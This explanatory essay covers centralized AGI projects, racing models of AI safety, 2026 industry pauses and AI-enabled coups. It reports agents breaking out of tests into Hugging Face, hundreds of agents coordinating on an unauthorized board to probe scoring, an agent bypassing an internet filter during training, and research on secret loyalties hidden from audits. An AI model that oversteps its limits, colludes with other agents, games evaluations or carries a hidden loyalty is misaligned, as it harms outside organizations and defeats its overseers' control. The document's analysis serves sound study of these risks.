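# Single national or international AGI projects and the risks of racing and of concentrated power

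## What a centralized AGI project is, and two ways to count a catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that does essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people do. A centralized AGI project is an organization, under one or more governments, that is the only one allowed or able to develop the most advanced AI in its territory. No such project exists as of late 2026, but researchers, commentators and company heads have proposed several, some national and some international. Supporters hope that a single project would end the race in which developers skimp on safety because a rival might get there first. Critics worry about what people could do if they controlled the only AGI in a country or in the world.

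### Terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A US federal document may now use the term for an ordinary chatbot, because an executive order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. People outside government still use the older sense. Meta's chief AI officer did so in a post, covered by Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, warning that people could lose control of a superintelligence.

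A trained AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called model weights, which developers find by running huge quantities of arithmetic over data. The processing power used to train and run a model is called compute, and is often measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Compute is much easier to control than weights because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which a government can find and count. Weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid to train it.

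Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims somebody intends for it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organization Forethought, assumes for the sake of argument that alignment succeeds. The first project to build AGI must still choose the document that governs how its system behaves, and the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word on what that document means and when to change it. Successful alignment therefore removes the danger of an AI that nobody controls, but it doesn't settle who controls the AI.

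### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. In the United States several compete, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes a Chinese field of technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours puts the present gap at about six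 and a half months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of up to nine. That gap is small for a country with roughly a sixteenth of American computing power, partly because Chinese developers learn from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow that work so closely.

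An American project that absorbed every American competitor would therefore still have Chinese ones half a year or so behind it.

### From regulated firms to a global monopoly

Centralization comes in degrees.

| Form | Who owns it | Who decides | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private firms | Shareholders | Boards and executives, within the law | Nobody by rule; in practice, anyone who cannot pay for the compute |
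| Private firms under government contract | Shareholders | The firm, with the state as a large customer that sets terms | Rivals miss the contract but may go on building |
| State shareholding | Private shareholders and the state | Depends on the votes and vetoes that come with the state's shares | Nobody by rule |
| One government project | The state, or a company that the state has put in sole charge | The executive branch, with whatever checks the law provides | Every other developer in the country, and all foreign states |
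| Multinational consortium | Member states, possibly with private investors | Member states, by an agreed voting rule | Other developers in member countries, and non-member states |
| Global monopoly | All states jointly, or whoever won | A world body, or the winner | Everyone else |

A government that buys a company's model gains leverage over the company, but the company keeps the weights and its competitors carry on. Owning shares does not necessarily bring control either. When Washington invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, it received about 9.9% of the common stock and no seat on the board, according to CoinGape. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated giving the American government a 5% stake in each of the leading AI companies, according to a Financial Times account cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A stake of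 that size would bring in money, but the government's say in the companies would depend on the terms. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports two sorts of proposals: publicly held shares without votes, which would pass AI profits on to citizens, and "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Because of that veto, a golden share can carry more control than a tenth of a company's stock, even if it represents a much smaller part of the company.

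Full state ownership is also different from centralization. A project is centralized if nobody else is allowed or able to build the most advanced AI. A state could buy every AI company and let them keep competing. It would then own the industry without having centralized it. It could also leave one company in private hands and forbid everyone else to train advanced models, which would create a centralized project with private shareholders. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs", while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government ownership and central management.

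The single government project is the first form in the table to meet that test. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what changes when several Western projects become one. The merged project has more resources than any of its predecessors, and fewer outsiders have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice in it. It is also closer to the government, partly because several projects would have to share the president's attention. The definition includes the words "in its territory", so one American project and one Chinese project could both meet it and still race each other as hard as the companies do now.

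In a consortium, several governments share the project and vote on it, in the hope that if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist. In its 2026 note, Forethought proposes offering states outside the consortium large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power over the project.

Central oversight of many developers does not make a centralized project. Altman reportedly described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff. The account comes from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays unnamed sources of The Information, so the details deserve some caution. One endgame is an inspectorate, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit and verify the work of laboratories around the world. Another is a consortium,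 modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, through which the main companies would channel their research. In the third, a single developer's self-improving AI lets it "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals need. Altman reportedly prefers the inspectorate and called the single winner terrible. The inspectorate would leave many developers in business, while the other two arrangements would leave one, or close to it.

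A single project could gain a global monopoly without a treaty by winning the race to AGI. In a 2026 note, Forethought supposes that AGI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to have it reaches superintelligence well before anyone else. The project might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. The world's arrangements would then depend on the project's choices, including whether to hand power back. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply. A consortium that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder still to restrain. On this account, each move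 from company to state to consortium removes an outside check, and any replacement has to come from inside the project. Forethought calls its picture of a rapid takeover speculative and allows that bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up.

### Two definitions of catastrophe

Two people could agree on every forecast about a centralized AGI project and still disagree on whether to build it, because they define catastrophe differently. The race-centered definition includes human extinction and permanent loss of control to AI, which racing between developers supposedly makes more likely. The concentration-centered definition adds permanent rule by a small group that controls AI.

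The broader count dates back to the paper that first set out the concept of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined such a risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into four groups, including "bangs" and "shrieks". A bang is a sudden extinction, such as an AI with badly chosen goals killing everyone. A shriek is a future in which advanced civilization arrives but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One example is a repressive world regime, which Bostrom wrote might come about if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and selected its goals. He thought the shrieks as a class had "substantial probability".

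Unlike the tyrannies of history, such a regime never ends. Bostrom called a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade extremely horrible, but he still classed it as endurable, in the technical sense that humanity could eventually recover. Much of the later argument depends on the factual question of whether AI could make a regime practically impossible to reverse, a condition called lock-in.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four groups with more exact ones: human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed"; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong. Bostrom complained that most earlier discussion had dealt with extinction alone, and judged the other classes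 comparably serious. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, reached a similar division. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (as quoted by Convergence Analysis) and names three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

Neither Ord nor Bostrom treats rule by a few as a catastrophe in itself. For Ord, the locked-in world must have little or no value, and for Bostrom, it must be dismally flawed. A small group that ruled well forever would therefore count as a catastrophe only under the concentration-centered definition. That stricter definition can be defended, but only by adding the premise that nobody could know in advance that permanent rulers would rule well, or remove them if they didn't. Bostrom's 2013 paper also gives a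 reason to want central authority. It lists the splintering of humanity into competing factions as a way to lose a good future, and suggests that the arrival of mature technology might be the last and best chance to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top.

There are also reasons to use the narrower count. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four broad approaches to defining the term and grants that a suitable notion of human extinction is one useful concept among them. One advantage is that people with different values can agree on whether extinction has happened. Bostrom concedes that extinction and stagnation can be identified descriptively, while flawed realization requires a value judgment. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control by default may also see little point in asking which humans would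 have controlled it.

### Where racing fits

Racing is a cause of catastrophe, so it belongs on neither list of outcomes. A race that ends with safe AI and free institutions has harmed nobody in the relevant sense. According to Forethought's 2024 analysis, developers under pressure find it harder to invest in safety, and harder to slow down in the period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work is most valuable. This raises the risks of AI takeover, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and a coup, since guarding against each takes time and investment. Racing therefore matters under both definitions of catastrophe. Concentration of power also matters under both, because it causes permanent rule by a few when someone exploits it. Since less racing is valuable because it reduces risks such as AI takeover, listing "less racing" and "less risk of AI takeover" as separate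 benefits of a single project counts one benefit twice.

A single project can reduce the risk of catastrophe under one definition and increase it under the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that several competing projects carry a 10% chance of extinction or loss of control and a 2% chance of permanent rule by a small group, and that a single project would change these to 7% and 6%. Under the race-centered definition, the risk falls from 10% to 7%. The concentration-centered definition also counts permanent rule, so the risk rises from 12% to 13%, assuming the outcomes are mutually exclusive and count as equally bad. If the single project raised the chance of permanent rule to only 4%, the total would fall to 11%, and the risk would be lower under both definitions.

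Centralization need not raise the risk of catastrophe under the concentration-centered definition. Forethought argues in a 2026 note that AGI from a private company would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's own governance, and that rule by one person would be likely in the first case and a major risk in the second. If the realistic alternative to a government project is one victorious company, a well-checked government project could make permanent rule by a few less likely. Neither definition settles whether to centralize, since even under the race-centered definition, a national project might only intensify the race with other states. It remains an open question whether putting AGI development into one project lowers the total danger, and under which definition.

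## Why competing developers may cut safety

The standard argument against racing is that developers skimp on safety for fear of losing. This leaves open how much care they give up and whether five competitors are much worse than two. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small game-theoretic model to answer both questions. Although the model's percentages should not be read as forecasts, they are useful because readers can trace them back to its assumptions.

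### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability represents its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because only the winner switches on its AI.

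A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the best team and the runner-up Δ. The leader chooses some safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

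s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e without tempting the runner-up, and it has no reason to be less safe than that. It sets s = min(1, Δ/e), which is the result in the paper. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalizes the model for two states, explains why the leader doesn't go higher. When the gap is smaller than e, the runner-up's own safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious.

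With full enmity and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The most capable team wins either way, so cutting safety only makes the winning AI more dangerous. If the teams could bind themselves to full safety, the leader would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

To get an average risk, let capabilities range from 0 to 1. The gap between the best two of n teams then averages 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average risk is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. At lower enmity some gaps are wide enough for the leader to be completely safe, which adds a term:

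risk = 1 − 1/(e(n + 1)) + (1 − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)).

For two teams at e = 0.5, this is about 42%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the general formula in the same form.

A team with no rivals has a payoff of s, so it chooses s = 1 and the risk is zero. (The formula does not cover this case. With n = 1 and full enmity it returns 50%, because it treats the missing rival as a team of capability zero.) At full enmity, going from five teams to two lowers the risk by 17 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by 67. Most of the benefit of merging therefore comes from the last merger, and a national project misses that benefit if a foreign competitor remains in the race.

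### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his coauthors also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Total ignorance sounds odd, but they thought it close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had and not how hard AI would be. Ignorant teams all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones mostly don't. With capabilities between 0 and 1, the formulas give these average risks:

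| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is riskier for teams to know every team's capabilities or only their own depends on the other parameters. In the table, at half enmity, the risk is higher when teams know only their own. At full enmity, the two conditions are equally risky until μ rises above 1. With two teams and μ = 2, the risk is 42% when teams know every team's capabilities and 33% when they know only their own.

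A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to skimping on safety, and it lowers the risk in every version of the model. More teams usually raise the risk, but when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, more teams can lower it. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. At μ = 5 and half enmity, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

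For five teams at full enmity, halving the enmity lowers the risk about as much as merging them into two teams. Either change brings it to about 67%. Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce enmity, a "windfall clause" under which firms promise to donate part of any very large profits from AI. Losing hurts less when the winner gives much of the prize away. If the firms valued the donated money as highly as their own profits, a pledge to donate half would cut the effective enmity from 1 to 0.5, and the two-team risk from 67% to 42%. But a firm powerful enough to collect the windfall might also be powerful enough to ignore the pledge.

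### Luck, time and desperate laggards

In the original model, the developer with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and his coauthors add luck, controlled by a parameter they call decisiveness. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as decisiveness grows, the higher score wins more reliably. By their formula, a score lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and a 99% chance at 50. Cutting corners improves a developer's chances little when luck mostly decides the race, so less decisive races are usually safer. The figures in the table assume perfect decisiveness, so they are toward the pessimistic end.

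The finding that information is dangerous also depends on how much luck affects the race. In one simulation at high enmity, knowing everyone's capabilities is riskier than secrecy only if decisiveness exceeds about 6. Emery-Xu and his coauthors conclude that openness helps early on, when nobody knows what will work, but can start a race to the bottom near the end. They also relax the assumption that the loser's precautions don't matter. If both sides run dangerous tests during the race, they invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit.

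Historical cases suggest that a mistaken belief about the gap between competitors can be enough to intensify a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A handful of chosen cases can illustrate a model but can't test it, and this one concerns the speed of a buildup more than accidents.

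*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models the race over time, and its results depart further from those of the original model. Two states learn about a technology step by step, and in each period either can wait or deploy what it has. A more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, a wider gap between the leader and the runner-up is never more dangerous than a narrow one, but in this model it can be. A laggard gives up if it is hopelessly behind or can live with losing. If it dreads losing and has a fair chance of winning by gambling, it deploys a technology that it barely understands. If that laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from a version that it understood better, and the shared risk would fall.

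China is roughly half a year behind. Whether it would take such a gamble depends on how its leaders would regard an American victory, which can't be determined from the model.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk. If a partial fix makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat less dangerous, a state that had been holding back may decide to deploy it. This happens mostly when enmity between the competitors is moderate. Bitter enemies would have deployed it anyway, so any safety improvement reduces the risk.

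There is some experimental support for the claim that developers who are behind cut safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants were only playing a game, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction, and willingness to take risks did not fully explain it.

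All these models treat safety as a developer's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that speed harms safety even if nobody chooses to skimp on it. Much safety research needs current AI systems, both as subjects and as assistants. If developers move through each level of capability twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. They therefore get less safety work done by the time any given level arrives.

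*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can favor a moratorium over a race. In its model, two countries choose between a moratorium and racing at a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster. As in the older model, much depends on the size of the winner's advantage. A country that would lose little by coming second has little reason to accept that risk to come first.

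### What the race models leave out

The most important omission from Armstrong and his coauthors' model is the danger of concentrated power. The model counts a disaster as a failure and any other outcome as a success for somebody. A would-be dictator who builds a perfectly safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and people outside the teams have no payoffs at all. The risk figures, including the zero for a lone team, therefore cover only accidents. More teams would not necessarily spread power more widely, because in the model the first to finish takes the prize however many compete, so competition affects only which team gains power.

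Concern about power nonetheless enters the model indirectly, through enmity (e). A developer who regards permanent rule by a rival as a catastrophe has an e close to 1, the level at which the formula predicts the deepest cuts to safety. In the race-centered analysis, then, people who worry about concentrated power chiefly in other people's hands make the race more dangerous.

Each team in the model also acts as a single decision-maker. A real project that absorbed five companies would inherit their staffs, preferred methods and rivalries, and the merger would remove enmity only to the extent that people stopped acting on it. Divisions could compete for computing power or for the credit of finishing first, and a manager might do less testing to beat another division's manager.

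The lone team also has no deadline. It takes no risks because it has no rivals and its payoff is the same whether it finishes in two years or in twenty. Real projects have budgets and elections to consider, and a later AGI would come too late to help some sick people. A monopoly would therefore still feel some pressure to hurry, though less than a competitor does.

The model can include foreign rivals as extra teams, but it gives every pair of teams the same enmity. Suppose instead that the leading company has a capability of 0.9, a domestic competitor has a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign competitor has a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 1. The domestic competitor would try to overtake if the leader's safety level rose above 0.5, and the foreign one would try if it rose above 0.3, so the leader settles on 0.3. If the two domestic companies merge and the new project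 is no more capable than the old leader, it still settles on 0.3. If the merger raises its capability to 1, its safety level rises to 0.4. The gain comes entirely from the longer lead, and the calculation leaves out whether the merger would make the foreign rival hurry.

A race between states carries dangers that a race between companies doesn't. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that, besides the risk of losing control of AI, the other side might win, and the race might start a war, for instance by making each government unsure of the balance of power or by tempting it to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush would be partly a response to a race China had not joined, and might lead China to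 join it.

### Competition and safety in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which had built much of its reputation on caution, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out what precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely resembles s = min(1, Δ/e), because the company's caution depends on the gap between it and its competitors.

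The trade-off between safety and speed also arises in ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how the companies delegate AI research, and the checking of that research, to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. People now slow this work down. Anthropic reports that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The paper, from the safety organization Apollo Research, cites competitive pressure as one reason for this delegation. That is plausible, since a company loses most by holding back when an early lead might become permanent. But a company without rivals would also want to stop paying for idle machines, so some of the delegation would probably happen anyway.

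The worst known accident of the year happened in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic's models had also breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

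The evidence doesn't establish that the race caused these incidents. METR's findings concern what the agents did and why, and a developer without competitors could misconfigure a test just as easily. Pistillo and colleagues report incidents at all the leading companies, which is equally consistent with common competitive pressure and with a technology that nobody yet knows how to contain. Separating the two explanations would require evidence from a leading developer without competitors, and none exists.

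The companies' next actions fit the simple race story less well. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Within three weeks, one of them had done so, at least partly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for release, and a delay of its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training, and the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top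 AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

So developers do sometimes pause even when their competitors don't. One reason may be that these accidents, unlike the disaster in the model, fell hardest on those responsible. A company whose agents break into another business has its own angry customers and lawyers to deal with, which gives it a selfish motive to prevent a repeat. The pauses also did little harm to the companies' competitive position. Two weeks is a small part of a lead measured in months, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its August and September pauses. All the pauses followed visible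 trouble, so they are better evidence that competition does not reduce safety to zero than that a company would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet caused any trouble.

Many people inside the companies appear to share that doubt. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of rival developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the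 means to slow down if that became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this as a demand to slow down at once.

Of the evidence from 2026, the statement comes closest to what the model predicts. Developers who know they are stuck in a bad equilibrium would be expected to ask an outside party to bind them all. Armstrong and his coauthors had suggested that teams might escape the race to the bottom by agreement. However, a company gives up nothing by signing, and one that is already ahead has less to fear from a shared limit on the pace of development than one that is trying to catch up.

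Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, distinguishes between what a company will do alone and what it will do only with others. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

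That exchange is a small race to be the safest, which the 2013 model does not allow for. In that model, safety makes a team's own AI more likely to work but never helps the team finish first. If customers, recruits or regulators reward a company for being careful, its rivals have a reason to copy it. However, they can reward only the care they can see. Embedded evaluators are easy to see and need not slow training much, but most customers cannot compare how many flagged transcripts a person reads each week at each company. The risky work also increasingly happens inside the companies, on systems that outsiders encounter only later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in its model of competing AI firms.

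Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

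## How one AI project could let a few people seize power and keep it

Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Plotters need soldiers to occupy the ministries, other soldiers to stay in their barracks, officials to carry out the new government's orders, and workers to keep the trains and power stations running.

In March 1920 a brigade of nationalist troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, as chancellor. The regular army would not fire on the brigade, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. In Chile in 1973, the people whose cooperation the plotters needed sided with them. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote that March, up from 36% in 1970. *Dimensional Characterization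 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that six months later he could do little to stop the military from defecting. But the generals still depended on thousands of people who could have disobeyed them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this dependence on other people. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controls the systems no longer needs to persuade people to do it. The report is mostly about seizing power in a single country, but they think similar dynamics could let someone take over the world. They consider the risk of AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to the risk of a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected.

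They also point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside, so a fairly small robot force might be enough. The Berlin case suggests a limit to that argument. Kapp had enough troops and the army stood aside, but resistance from clerks and strikers defeated him. A robot brigade would have had the same problem unless AI could also run the ministries and much of the economy.

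### Loyal AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access

The route to a coup that needs the least conspiracy starts with ordinary procurement. A government that puts AI into its army and ministries has to decide whose orders the systems follow, and the obvious choice is the person at the top of the chain of command. Human subordinates answer to the same person, but they can resign, leak or refuse. An AI built to obey the head of an institution would do none of these unless its developers had trained it to refuse unlawful orders. As such systems replace staff, the leader needs the consent of fewer people, even if each replacement is only meant to save money.

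Merging several AI projects into one changes this danger less than one might expect, because a president can demand obedience from five suppliers as well as from one. But getting five to agree is harder, and a ministry that buys from several can use one company's model to check another's. With a single supplier, one decision about which orders the AI refuses applies to every drone and automated clerk. If the project belongs to the executive branch, the president may also have authority over the people who write the rules meant to restrain the president.

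A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Someone inside a project could tamper with the training so that the model behaves normally in tests but later acts for that person or group, perhaps once the army has deployed it. Davidson and his coauthors warn that a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, because developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave test models a hidden loyalty to a politician. Outside testing mostly missed it, although checks of the training data could pick out the planted examples.

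Having several projects creates more places to plant a secret loyalty, but each secret loyalty would reach fewer systems. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each project has an independent 4% chance of harboring one. With five projects, the chance that at least one does rises to about 18%. But whoever corrupted a single project would control every advanced system in the country, while whoever corrupted one of five would face the other four companies' systems. Five projects are more dangerous if a coup needs only a few battalions of robots, because one corrupted supplier might be enough, whereas a single project is more dangerous if the plotters need the whole state to obey.

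The most direct consequence of centralization is exclusive access, where a few senior people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. They could use it to build up their power until they can take over, without the army having to adopt their systems first. Davidson and his coauthors expect this danger to grow once AI can do AI research and widen the leader's advantage.

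When several companies are within months of each other, they all have similar AI. If there is only a single project, no one else in the country has comparable AI, and fewer outsiders can spot malpractice. The remaining domestic check on the project's leaders then comes largely from their own staff, and this check weakens as AI takes over the research and the leaders need fewer people.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organizations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the model makes some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly because a smaller coalition could now cause targeted disruption. This limited claim seems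 right, because plotters who wanted to disable a communications network previously had to recruit a team of expert hackers, any of whom might have revealed the plot.

*The coup that arrived early* (2026), a critical reading of the report by Davidson and his coauthors, goes too far in concluding that the report's threat models now resemble "a description of the present". For a time only a few organizations could use Mythos, which fits the description of exclusive access. But being able to break into a ministry's computers falls far short of being able to make the ministry obey, and nobody has used Mythos to seize power.

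### How a regime could outlast its founders

A coup counts as a catastrophe under the concentration-centered definition only if the resulting regime is permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that AGI would make a nearly permanent regime technically feasible. They assume an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but not necessarily a superintelligent one. They define lock-in as any moment after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely, which covers human extinction as well as a regime that is practically impossible to reverse.

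The regime first has to preserve its aims. A written constitution has gaps, and after the founders die their heirs argue about what it meant. An AI could spend years learning what the founders wanted and then answer questions they never considered. The regime would store copies of the AI in many places and compare them regularly to repair any damage. If each copy of a piece of data had an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it would be wrong about 0.001% of the time. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy.

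The regime would next have to keep its AI systems faithful while they work. To govern, they have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might alter their values. The regime could reset the systems often and have versions that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original AI, brief each slightly differently, and have them vote. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious regime could keep the argument away from them, or even halt all progress in philosophy.

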